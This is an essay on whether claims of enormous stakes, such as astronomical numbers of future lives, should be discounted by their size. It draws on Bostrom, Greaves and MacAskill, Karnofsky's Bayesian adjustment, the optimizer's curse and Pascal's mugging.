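# Discounting Claims of Astronomical Stakes: Rational Skepticism About Magnitude

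## Large claimed stakes and expected value

People often argue for an action by citing how many lives it would affect. A charity might tell donors that their money will help thousands, and since the early 2000s some philosophers have argued that choices made soon could decide whether 10^24 people (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) ever live. An action's *claimed stakes* are the number of lives, or the amount of value, said to depend on it. Many people's concern does not grow in proportion to claimed stakes. They may be handling large numbers badly, or they may be reasoning well, because a larger number is more likely to be an exaggeration and hardly anyone is ever in a position to affect so many people. Whether that defence works depends on how fast a claim loses credibility as its number grows.

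### Expected value and evidence

The *expected value* of an action is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The bet is worth $1 on average (half of $6 minus half of $4), so someone who wants money should take it. By the same calculation, a 1-in-100 chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 10 lives. One argument for choosing by expected value is that, over many bets, the average winnings settle near the calculated average. This argument is weaker when the bet concerns the survival of the species, because nobody can repeat it.

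A *prior* is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before considering the evidence. Suppose a jar holds 1,024 fair coins and one coin with heads on both sides. A woman who draws a coin at random should start with a prior of 1 in 1,025 that it is two-headed. She tosses it and it lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so this result is twice as probable if her coin is two-headed as if it is fair. The *likelihood ratio* is therefore two to one, and evidence with that ratio is one *bit* of evidence. Ten heads in a row provide ten bits, a ratio of 2^10, or 1,024 to one. The odds against her coin being two-headed started at 1,024 to one, so she should now think it equally likely to be two-headed or fair. Twenty bits would overcome odds of about a million to one.

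*Scope insensitivity* is concern, or willingness to pay, that barely changes when the number affected changes greatly. For example, a donor might give $50 to save a thousand strangers and only $55 to save a million. In a much-cited survey, people offered about as much to save 2,000 seabirds as to save 200,000. Such similar donations are hard to defend if the donor fully believes both numbers and values every life equally. Most of what follows concerns the first condition, whether the donor fully believes the numbers.

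### Where the astronomical figures come from

Much of the modern argument goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated how many lives humanity forgoes for every century it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed 10^13 stars, each with a planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology, that performs 10^42 operations per second. He allowed 10^17 operations per second for a human brain. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10^38 simulated people at any moment, or 10^38 lives per century if each lasts a hundred years. For readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer, he also assumed 10^10 biological humans per star, which gives 10^23 people and still means more than ten trillion potential lives lost for every second of delay.

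Bostrom cared less about the exact figures than about their being huge. He concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Since galaxies last for billions of years, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of never settling them would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* suggests using "astronomical waste" for what is lost through delay and "astronomical stakes" for what extinction would destroy, which is what matters here.

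In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom widened the region to every star that probes from Earth could reach before the expansion of the universe carries it away. Pablo (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Bostrom's range as 10^18 to 10^20 stars. In the passage that the LessWrong page *Nick Bostrom: How big is the cosmic endowment?* reproduces, Bostrom assumes that one star in ten has a habitable planet, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years, with each person living a century. That makes 10^16 lives per planet and an average of 10^15 per star, so 10^20 stars yield 10^35 lives. His estimate for digital minds instead assumes solar collectors around every star, powering computers that run close to the physical limit of energy efficiency. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the relevant chapter, puts the total at 10^85 operations, enough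 for 10^58 emulated lives. Both estimates assume that no aliens reached these stars first.

These totals are very sensitive to their inputs. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* runs a parallel calculation: 4 × 10^20 stars, 10^42 operations per second at each, 10^25 people per star, and a billion years of starlight. It ends at 10^54 years of good life, with the warning "extreme handwaving". In hundred-year lives that is 10^52, about a million times fewer than Bostrom's 10^58, though both figures are supposed to be lower bounds. (Arbital's own allowance for a brain is 10^16 operations per second, which would give 10^26 people per star. At this scale a factor of ten can go missing without anyone minding.)

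All of these are counts of lives that could exist if the assumptions hold. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend strong longtermism, which holds that what matters most about people's choices today is how they affect the far future. They needed an expected number of lives to compare ways of spending money. They took their scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), which gives about 100 billion, or 10^11, as the number of people who have lived so far.

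| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth, lifespan of a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

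An expected number requires a probability for each row. Greaves and MacAskill point out that, because the rows are so far apart, the largest one with any real probability effectively determines the total. A 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives, and how the other 99.99% is divided hardly matters. A 50% chance that there will be no future people has far less effect, since it only halves the expected number.

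Their main estimate is 10^24, which they consider lower than any reasonable calculation would give. Their low estimate, 10^18, assumes a one-in-a-billion chance of the biological Solar System scenario and no chance of anything larger. Their restricted estimate, 10^14, uses only the first row of their table. In its *Summary* of the paper, the Global Priorities Institute reaches 10^14 differently, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years on Earth, with ten billion lives in each century. The paper has since become a standard statement of the view, and Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) included it in *Essays on Longtermism*, whose contributors include critics.

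### Discounting by size

Suppose a claim puts the stakes of an action at N lives, and P(N) is the probability that the action really does affect that many. The thesis is that P(N) falls as N rises. Concern should depend on the product N × P(N), so it need not grow with N.

There are two separate reasons to discount claims of astronomical stakes. First, carelessness, salesmanship and invention can all inflate a number without any change in how many people are affected, so large claims should contain more exaggeration than small ones. Second, very few people can ever be in a position where an enormous number of others depend on them. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020), one of the two philosophers behind the case for strong longtermism, considers it quite unlikely that people today are at the most influential moment in a vast future.

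Discounting a claim by its size differs from holding that extra lives matter less, because someone who discounts this way can value the billionth life as much as the first and lower only the probability that the claim is true. It also differs from ignoring small probabilities, because the discounter still includes a one-in-a-billion chance in the expected value calculation, but holds that the chance falls when the speaker claims stakes a thousand times larger.

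These views respond differently to good evidence. Enough bits of evidence will raise P(N) and restore the discounter's concern, while someone who has stopped counting lives beyond some limit will be unmoved even by proof that the lives are real. The rival views have other problems too. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes an agent that values nothing beyond a fixed total and so, once it reaches that total, has no reason to do anything, including stay alive. The same essay illustrates the problem with ignoring small probabilities through a man who treats any chance of 1 in 20 or less as zero. A friend offers to pay him a penny whenever a twenty-sided die shows 1 to 19, if he will pay a ruinous sum whenever it shows 20. By his rule he cannot lose, so he keeps playing until he has nothing left.

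Greaves and MacAskill discuss a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18), which saves a million in expectation. Many people would still save the thousand. If one in a trillion is the right probability, a discounter can accept the arithmetic and even the conclusion that the gamble is better. The discounter objects to choosing that probability first and the quintillion afterwards, as though the two were unrelated.

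### Three rates of decline

The expected number of lives at stake, N × P(N), can grow even as P(N) falls. If a billion-life claim were a thousand times less credible than a thousand-life claim, it would still deserve a thousand times the concern. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* separates three cases, in which the probability shrinks more slowly than the claimed amount grows, exactly as fast, or faster. The table shows one case per row. Each row starts with a 1-in-100 chance that a claim about 1,000 lives is true, and each step to the right multiplies N by a thousand. The probability drops tenfold at each step in the first row, a thousandfold in the second and a millionfold in the third.

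| How P(N) falls | N = 1,000 | N = 1 million | N = 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More slowly than N grows | P = 1 in 100; N × P = 10 | P = 1 in 1,000; N × P = 1,000 | P = 1 in 10,000; N × P = 100,000 |
| In proportion | P = 1 in 100; N × P = 10 | P = 1 in 100,000; N × P = 10 | P = 1 in 100 million; N × P = 10 |
| Faster than N grows | P = 1 in 100; N × P = 10 | P = 1 in 100 million; N × P = 0.01 | P = 1 in 100 trillion; N × P = 0.00001 |

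In the first row, larger claims have higher expected value, so a speaker who is refused can name a bigger number. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about this case, in which a stranger without evidence promises something so vast that expected value seems to favour paying him. In the second row, the size of a claim doesn't affect its expected value, so a person who is as concerned by a claim about a thousand lives as by one about a billion is calculating correctly. In the third row, larger claims have lower expected value, so a speaker who wants help would do better to ask on behalf of fewer people.

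The essay argues for the second row over the third because splitting a deal into smaller ones can change the agent's decision under the third. Suppose a stranger asks for a penny 2,000 times, with a small promise each time, instead of asking once for $20 with a large promise. Under the third row, an agent might accept all the small deals and refuse the large one, even though the totals are the same. Under the second, it treats them alike. This argument is weaker than it looks, since an agent who knows that 1,999 more requests are coming can judge the series as a single claim. Credibility also doesn't have to fall at one rate. It could fall gently up to the size of promise that people sometimes keep, and steeply after that.

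The test also ignores the possibility that an exaggerated claim may be partly true, because N × P(N) counts only the chance that the claim is true as stated. If a claim about a million lives has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being accurate and a 1-in-10 chance of really concerning a thousand, the first possibility contributes 10 expected lives and the second contributes 100. Disbelieving the stated figure is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the claim.

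Before any of the corrections that critics have proposed, the astronomical figures seem at first to fit the top row clearly. N grows by a factor of 10^31 between the first and last scenarios in Greaves and MacAskill's table, so the last would have to be at least 10^31 times less probable to carry no more weight than the first. They think such confidence is indefensible, because no known scientific obstacle rules out space settlement or digital minds. They ask how surprised a reader would be to learn that civilisation had spread across many solar systems, compared with winning the lottery. The odds of winning a lottery jackpot are perhaps one in a hundred million (10^8), nowhere near one in 10^31. Greaves and MacAskill seem to be right about the size of the future, since estimates of the number of stars do not come from someone trying to get the reader's money.

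But a large future doesn't by itself make the stakes of an action large. N counts the lives that depend on the action, so P(N) also has to account for whether the action makes the difference. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the Spaceguard Survey, NASA's search for dangerous asteroids, cut the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10^-16 for every $100 spent. That comes to 500 million lives per $100 on their main estimate of the future, 500 on the low estimate and 0.05 on the restricted one, against 0.025 for insecticide-treated bednets, their benchmark for doing good in the near term. The probability of making a difference is the same in all three calculations, while the number of lives grows by a factor of ten billion from the restricted estimate to the main one. Someone who discounts large claims has to say that the probability should fall as the number of lives grows. That is an awkward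 claim to make about asteroids, because an asteroid's orbit doesn't depend on how many descendants people on Earth would have.

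## Marking down rough estimates

Someone can doubt a figure like 500 million lives per $100 without holding unusual views about asteroids. The figure is the product of several guesses, and each added guess can take it further from the truth. Karnofsky (2011) based an argument on this worry in *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*. He was a co-founder of GiveWell, which rates charities by the good they do per dollar. He had met many people who thought that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones, because saving the human race is worth so much that any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

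Karnofsky thinks it is a mistake to use a rough estimate as an expected value just because it is unbiased, meaning as likely to be too low as too high. People who claim astronomical stakes often reason this way, while conceding that their estimates are rough. He imagines a man who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and who makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If the man takes his guess literally, he should let the child drown.

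Allowing for some waste doesn't correct errors in the original estimate. In 2010 Will Crouch, now William MacAskill, defended a deworming charity by assuming that the quarter of its budget outside its main programmes achieved nothing. This raised the cost of a year of healthy life from $3.40 to $4.60, which still looked excellent. But the $3.40 was itself a rough estimate, and in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky reported major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such figures.

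### The beer-rating formula

Suppose a new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, dealt with the same problem by using a formula:

rating = v/(v + m) × R + m/(v + m) × C

R is a beer's average review, v is how many reviews it has, and C is the average across the whole site, which was 3.66 when Karnofsky wrote. The site set m to 10, so in effect every beer starts with ten imaginary reviews of 3.66. One real five-star review lifts it only to 3.78, ten lift it to 4.33, and a hundred lift it to 4.88. With the same settings, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

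The score depends heavily on m. A beer with ten five-star reviews scores 4.88 if m is 1 and 3.78 if m is 100. Karnofsky could see no formal justification for choosing 10, but for beers the right m can in principle be calculated. It is the variance among reviews of a single beer divided by the variance in quality among beers, and the site has the data to estimate both. (Variance measures how widely values spread. It is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly a typical distance from the average.) For charities, m is harder to estimate because nobody has measured how much good most of them do. Karnofsky also couldn't say whether the estimate for a deworming charity should start from the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities.

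### Weighing an estimate against a prior

Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky used two normal distributions, or bell curves. The first is the prior, which describes the true value V of an action before anyone estimates it, and has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The second describes the error X − V in an estimate X, and has mean zero and standard deviation s. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request.

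By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible V, given the estimate, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting X if V is the truth. Multiplying the two bell curves gives something proportional to

exp[ −(V − μ)²/(2σ²) − (X − V)²/(2s²) ]

As a function of V this is another bell curve, and its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (V − μ)/σ² = (X − V)/s², and solving for V gives

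adjusted value = (μ/σ² + X/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

The adjusted value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance. A precise estimate hardly moves and a very rough one ends up close to the prior mean. This is *Bayesian adjustment*: moving a rough estimate toward what one expected beforehand, by more the less reliable it is. (The beer formula is a special case, since the average of v reviews has a variance v times smaller than that of one review.)

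The same weighting works for two pieces of evidence. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest and water quality interventions* applies it to a water programme in Kenya. Direct evidence suggested that the programme cut deaths by about 8%, and indirect evidence suggested 3.5%. Because the direct figure was much less certain, the indirect one got three-quarters of the weight. The combined estimate was 4.6%, compared with 5.75% for a plain average.

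### When the error grows with the claim

Karnofsky then turned to Pascal's mugging. He measured value in units that give the prior a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone says that an action is worth X, and the estimate is so rough that the right number could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky represents this as an error with a standard deviation of X. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and s = X, the formula becomes

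(X/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

| Claimed value X | Weight on the claim, 1/(X² + 1) | Adjusted value, X/(X² + 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1/101 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 1/10,001 | 0.01 |

When the claim grows tenfold, the variance of its error grows a hundredfold. The claim's weight therefore falls by a factor of about a hundred, and the adjusted value falls by a factor of about ten. A speaker who wants help would do best to claim a value of 1.

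A flat discount can give very different results. Someone might say that a claim of X is 99.99% likely to be worthless, which sounds very cautious, and so value it at 0.0001X. For a claim of 100, this agrees with Karnofsky's formula, since both give 0.01. For a claim of a million, the flat discount leaves 100, while the formula leaves one millionth.

Larger claims count for less here only because the error is assumed to grow in proportion to the claim. If the error had a standard deviation of 10 regardless of the claim, the adjusted value would be X/101, and a claim a thousand times larger would deserve a thousand times the concern. If the variance of the error grew in proportion to X, the adjusted value would be X/(X + 1), which levels off at 1. Karnofsky's assumption is reasonable for estimates made by multiplication, because an input wrong by half makes the product wrong by half, however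 large the product.

More evidence can reduce the discount on a large claim, but it may take a lot. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n. For a claim of 10 with an error of 10, raising the adjusted value from 0.099 to 5 would take a hundred independent estimates. This is why Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. A hundred calculations that all use the same guess about the number of future people would hardly help.

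### The optimizer's curse

Donors usually compare many estimates and choose the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who does this should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose two charities would each save exactly 100 lives with a donor's money. An analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to be 90 or 110, so it is right on average. There are four equally likely pairs of estimates, and in three of them at least one estimate is 110. The donor picks the charity with the higher estimate, which averages 105, but her money saves only 100 lives. If both estimates shared the same error, so that both were 90 or both were 110, the higher estimate would average 100 and there would be no bias.

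*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that this holds generally. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value can't be higher. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option, whose overestimate averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

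With three equally good options and normally distributed errors, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54. The bias shrinks when the options differ in true value. If three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the donor picks the best option 73% of the time. If they lie three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate is 0.07. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the 0.54 figure, replacing the 0.22 in the 2006 paper after a consultant noticed an error.

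Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the donor's error is in expecting too much from the choice, which may still be the right one. If all the estimates are equally rough and the prior is the same for every option, adjusting them leaves their order unchanged. But the choice itself can be wrong when some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose the true values of charities vary with a standard deviation of 100 lives. A careful estimate with an error of 50 lives should then get a weight of 0.8, and a speculative one with an error of 300 should get 0.1. If the careful estimate for one charity is 150 lives above average and the speculative estimate for another is 600 above, the adjusted figures are 120 and 60, so the donor should choose the charity with the lower original estimate.

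Anyone who ranks causes by their claimed stakes is comparing estimates that may be off by a few per cent with others that may be off by many powers of ten. The rough estimates are likely to fill the top places whether or not they deserve them. An error about the size of the future matters less when comparing projects to prevent extinction with each other, because it inflates all their estimates together.

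Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank options by their values after Bayesian adjustment, which removes the expected disappointment if the prior is right. Ben-Haim asks where one would get the probability distributions. A former GiveWell analyst argues in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* that the remedy may be excellent for an organisation with plenty of past forecasts and measured results, but that philanthropists rarely have either. Karnofsky says that he relies on intuition for a prior, because his brain takes in more information than he could put into a formula. The analyst replies that if Karnofsky really had a prior, he could draw it and do the calculation, and that he is just describing ordinary critical thinking. That seems fair, though ordinary critical thinking can still give the right answer. GiveWell explains in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty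 in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it mostly deals with the curse by marking down doubtful inputs, and admits that it hasn't always done so.

### Thin and heavy tails

Using a normal prior strongly affects Karnofsky's result. A normal distribution has very thin tails, meaning that it gives very little probability to values far from the middle. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability that an action is worth 10 or more is about 1 in 10^23, so someone with this prior has almost ruled out large values before hearing any evidence.

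One of Karnofsky's own charts shows how odd the results can be. It combines this prior with an estimate of 10 whose error is only 1, and the adjusted value is 5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that the prior and the estimate can't both be right, since they hardly overlap. If both curves were correct, the chance of an estimate that high would be less than one in a trillion. Someone who sees one should suspect the prior instead of splitting the difference. (Some readers took the charts as deliberately artificial illustrations of the formula.)

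There is also evidence that a normal prior is wrong for charities. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013) quotes Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving work in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, the probability that a charity is more than seven standard deviations above the mean is one in hundreds of billions.

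A *heavy-tailed prior* treats very large values as rare, but not vanishingly rare. One example is a power law, under which the share of actions worth more than V is proportional to V^(−a). If a = 1, actions worth at least ten times as much are ten times rarer. Suppose also that the estimate has a lognormal error, which means that the error in its natural logarithm is normally distributed, with standard deviation s. A typical error of a factor of ten in either direction corresponds to s = 2.3.

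The derivation is much like the previous one. Let u be the natural logarithm of V. In terms of u, the prior is proportional to exp(−au) and the error is a bell curve, so their product is proportional to

exp[ −au − (ln X − u)²/(2s²) ]

Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives u = ln X − as². The result is a bell curve in u with this centre and the same standard deviation s. Converting back from logarithms gives

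median of V = X × exp(−as²)

mean of V = X × exp(−as² + s²/2)

With a = 1 and s = 2.3, the median is about 1/200 of the claim and the mean about 1/14. The mean is higher because there is a small chance that the true value is far above the median, and expected-value calculations use the mean. The discount is severe, but it is the same fraction for every claim as long as the result stays well above the smallest value that the power law covers, so a claim of stakes a thousand times larger deserves a thousand times more concern.

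A lognormal prior, in which the logarithm of V follows a bell curve, falls between the normal and the power law. If its spread equals the error's and the typical action has a value of 1, the adjusted median is the square root of the claim. The table compares the three priors, with an error as large as the claim in the normal column and a tenfold error in the other two.

| Claim | Adjusted median, normal prior | Adjusted median, lognormal prior | Adjusted median, power law (a = 1) |
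| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 million | 0.00000001 | 10,000 | 500,000 |

The error is proportional to the claim in all three columns. But larger claims lose value only under the normal prior, so Karnofsky's most striking result depends on that prior's thin tails.

Karnofsky disagreed. In remarks that Kaas quotes, he said that the crucial question was whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, and that even most power laws would lead to the same broad conclusions. The formulas contradict this for estimates with a fixed proportional error. If a = 2, the probability falls a hundredfold whenever X rises tenfold, which easily passes his test. A tenfold error then cuts the median about 40,000-fold and the mean about 2,800-fold. Few projects would still look worthwhile after such a cut, but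 it is the same for a claim of a billion as for a claim of a trillion. For concern to stop growing under a power law, larger claims would need larger proportional errors, perhaps a factor of ten for millions of lives and a factor of a thousand for trillions. That may well be true of many claims, but it depends on how people make estimates, not on the prior.

### Does the adjustment rule out work on extinction?

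Kaas wrote his reply with funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI. MIRI relied on the kind of donation that Karnofsky's argument seemed to discourage. The reply is about charities that try to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential.

Kaas accepts that rough evidence for a high return should often change our estimate very little. He imagines a charity whose invention is worth nothing with probability 0.4999, has a return of 1 with probability 0.5, and cures lung cancer, for a return of 100, with probability 0.0001. A study puts the return at 100, but its method gives the right answer half the time and otherwise gives one of the three answers at random. This result is four times as likely if the return is 100 as if it isn't, so it provides two bits of evidence. The chance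 of the cure rises to about 4 in 10,000, and the expected return rises from 0.51 to 0.54, whereas someone who took the study literally would have used 100.

He denies that this reasoning rules out existential risk charities as a class. His best example is the asteroid search. Impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happen about once in a hundred million years, or one chance in a million per century. Astronomers ruled out an imminent one for about $100 million. If every such impact would cause extinction, each $10,000 saved, in expectation, about one present life and one ten-billionth of humanity's future. International aid could save a life for about $1,000, so the asteroid search competes if a donor values humanity's whole future at ten times the lives of everyone now living. Bayesian adjustment would change this estimate little, because its error is modest. To reject the search,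 the donor would need a prior that almost excluded such cost-effective opportunities from the start.

Shulman used this to make what he called a charity doomsday argument. If humanity has a good chance of lasting long enough to build an advanced civilisation, then some efforts to protect it, such as tracking asteroids, are immensely cost-effective. Under a normal prior, such cost-effective charities practically don't exist. Anyone who holds that prior should therefore conclude, without examining any specific threat, that humanity is doomed or at least that its future is limited. Critics call priors that assign so little probability to large benefits dogmatic.

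Kaas's other main example is weaker. Anna Salamon had estimated that research into AI risk saved eight present lives per dollar in expectation, making it roughly ten thousand times better than aid. Kaas argues that a donor who still preferred aid would have to give the estimate no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of being correct, which he considers extreme. But he treats the estimate as either right or worthless, when it could also be partly right. Under a power law with a = 1, a typical error of a factor of about 70 in either direction would cut the mean ten-thousandfold, again provided the result stays well above the bottom of the power law. An error that large doesn't seem outlandish for a guess about how many lives a dollar of research will save. So a donor could reject this estimate because it is rough, without having an extreme prior.

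Kaas also tests a power law with a = 1.5. Under this prior, one charity in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Overcoming odds of a million to one takes about 20 bits of evidence, but he thinks many of those bits are easy to get, because almost all of the million charities are obviously not attempting anything so large. He compares this to meeting a friend in a foreign country. The odds against its being that person may have been billions to one, but seeing the friend's face is enough to overcome them. The comparison shows that a tiny prior needn't be final, but it is generous to charities, because a familiar face is far better evidence than most estimates of cost-effectiveness, and a donor who helps to prevent extinction may never find out whether the money mattered.

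He also warns against counting the same doubt twice. The people who produce an estimate may already have lowered it because it looked too good, as GiveWell does with its inputs. A donor who then applies the full adjustment again will be too pessimistic.

Karnofsky (2014) gave his considered answer a year later, in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. He says that he had long thought reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause, and that his method can't settle by itself where anyone should donate. He rejects giving to a project when the arguments for it are weak and only the size of the payoff makes it attractive. He would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but would refuse to give $1 to a random person on the street who promised to save N lives.

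Karnofsky also says that his prior is about how good a bet an action is, as judged by someone well informed, and that critics misread it as a claim about outcomes. In his example, a naive investor makes a hundred investments, and a few may pay off enormously even though each was a bad bet when he made it. Karnofsky can therefore expect humanity to have a vast future and still doubt that a particular donor has found a cheap way to secure it. This makes the charity doomsday argument much weaker, but it doesn't address the asteroid search, which informed people could recognise in advance as an excellent bet.

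Karnofsky's answer is strongest against a common way of assigning probabilities. Someone hears that a donation will save 10^50 future lives, doesn't feel sure enough to give this a probability below one in a million, and ends up with 10^44 expected lives. In trying to avoid overconfidence, they have become nearly certain that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable. Karnofsky points out that people can't assign a probability of at least one in a million to every claim they are unsure about, because the probabilities of incompatible claims would soon add up to more than 100%. Greaves and MacAskill's case for taking the largest futures seriously is less vulnerable to this objection, but it doesn't extend to claims that a particular donation will secure such a future.

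Karnofsky handles the 10^50 lives by treating the calculation as one model among several. He argues that if its true result could lie almost anywhere from zero to 10^49, it provides almost no information, and a donor should fall back on what donations to charity usually achieve. He thinks this works for heavy-tailed priors as well as normal ones. It does work for the median, but a heavy-tailed prior can have an enormous mean before any estimate is considered, and under a power law with a ≤ 1 the mean is infinite, so falling back on the prior does not bring expected value down to an ordinary level. In a note added that July, Karnofsky explained that he used medians because very heavy tails produce unrealistically high means. He believed that his qualitative points held for means too, but had not worked out an example.

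Neither Karnofsky nor Kaas would give money to someone just for naming a large enough number. But the adjustment formulas don't fit that case well, because they require a figure for the typical error. In an asteroid survey or a medical trial, that error comes from an attempt to measure something. A stranger who promises to save 10^50 lives hasn't measured anything and could just as easily have said 10^60.

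## Promises whose size costs nothing to state

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world, which he claims is a simulation, to create and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of threes with that many layers, and 3^^^^3 is far larger again. The threat is almost certainly empty, but suppose its probability is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying that probability by 3^^^^3 still gives an expected death toll of roughly 3^^^^3.

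The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that the infinite reward of heaven makes it worth betting on God, however unlikely it is that God exists. The mugger's argument needs only finite stakes. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay the mugger. He worried that a philosopher could, as a joke, take control of an AI that calculated expected values without this reluctance.

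A policy of ignoring all blackmail is an easy answer to threats. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, points out that it doesn't help against a mugger who makes a promise. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents that version as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the amount, and Pascal replies that he finds this much less likely, since he doubts the man even has 20,000 livres.

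So the mugger changes his approach and claims to have magical powers. Before naming any reward, he asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and calculates the offer's expected value as 100, so he hands the wallet over.

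### Who goes first

*Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) argues that Pascal's mistake is to go first. Baumann describes a game in which two players each name a number, and the second player wins if their number is higher. Few people would play it if they had to go first. Pascal in effect names 10^16, and the mugger replies with 10^18. Baumann denies that any single probability covers every promise, because the mugger is less likely to deliver a larger sum. Pascal had already made this point about the 20,000 livres and, as Baumann observes, the mugger didn't object.

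*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that this works for money but not for magic. A man with a purse can pay 100 livres more easily than 20,000, but someone who can create any number of happy days can create 10^18 as easily as ten. Pascal's confidence in the promise should then depend on how likely the magic is to exist, not on how many days he is promised.

The objection is right about how hard the promise would be to keep, but it leaves out what Pascal learns from hearing the promise. Before the mugger names a figure, Pascal can coherently assign a probability of 1 in 10^16 to the mugger keeping whatever promise he makes. Once Pascal hears the figure, he should ask how likely someone with real powers would be to name it, compared with a liar. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue, and in it the mugger concedes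 that Pascal may lower the probability at this point.

### One honest speaker among a thousand liars

Suppose that 1,001 strangers make promises, and that one of them is honest, meaning that he promises only what he can and will do. Let a(N) be the probability that the honest speaker promises to save N lives, and b(N) the probability that any given liar does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who promises N lives is honest is

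a(N) / (a(N) + 1,000 × b(N))

A liar can promise a large number of lives as easily as a small one, so suppose that liars prefer large numbers. They promise ten lives 10% of the time and a billion lives 50% of the time, while an honest speaker promises ten lives 50% of the time. If there are 1,000 liars for every honest speaker, someone who promises ten lives is honest with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 100), or 1 in 201, and the promise is worth about 0.05 expected lives. The expected value of a promise of a billion lives depends on how often an honest speaker could make it.

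| Chance that the honest speaker promises a billion lives | Probability that someone who promises a billion is honest | Expected lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2, the same as a liar | 1 in 1,001 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 40 million | about 1 in 20 billion | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100 billion | about 1 in 50 trillion | 0.00002 |

In the first row, the vast promise is no evidence about honesty, since honest and dishonest speakers make it equally often. The listener still has far more reason to pay than for ten lives, because the number of lives is larger and the probability is almost the same. In the second row, the vast promise is about 2,500 times less credible than the modest one but still worth 40,000 times as much. It would be worth no more than the modest one only if an honest speaker made it less than about once in 40 million times.

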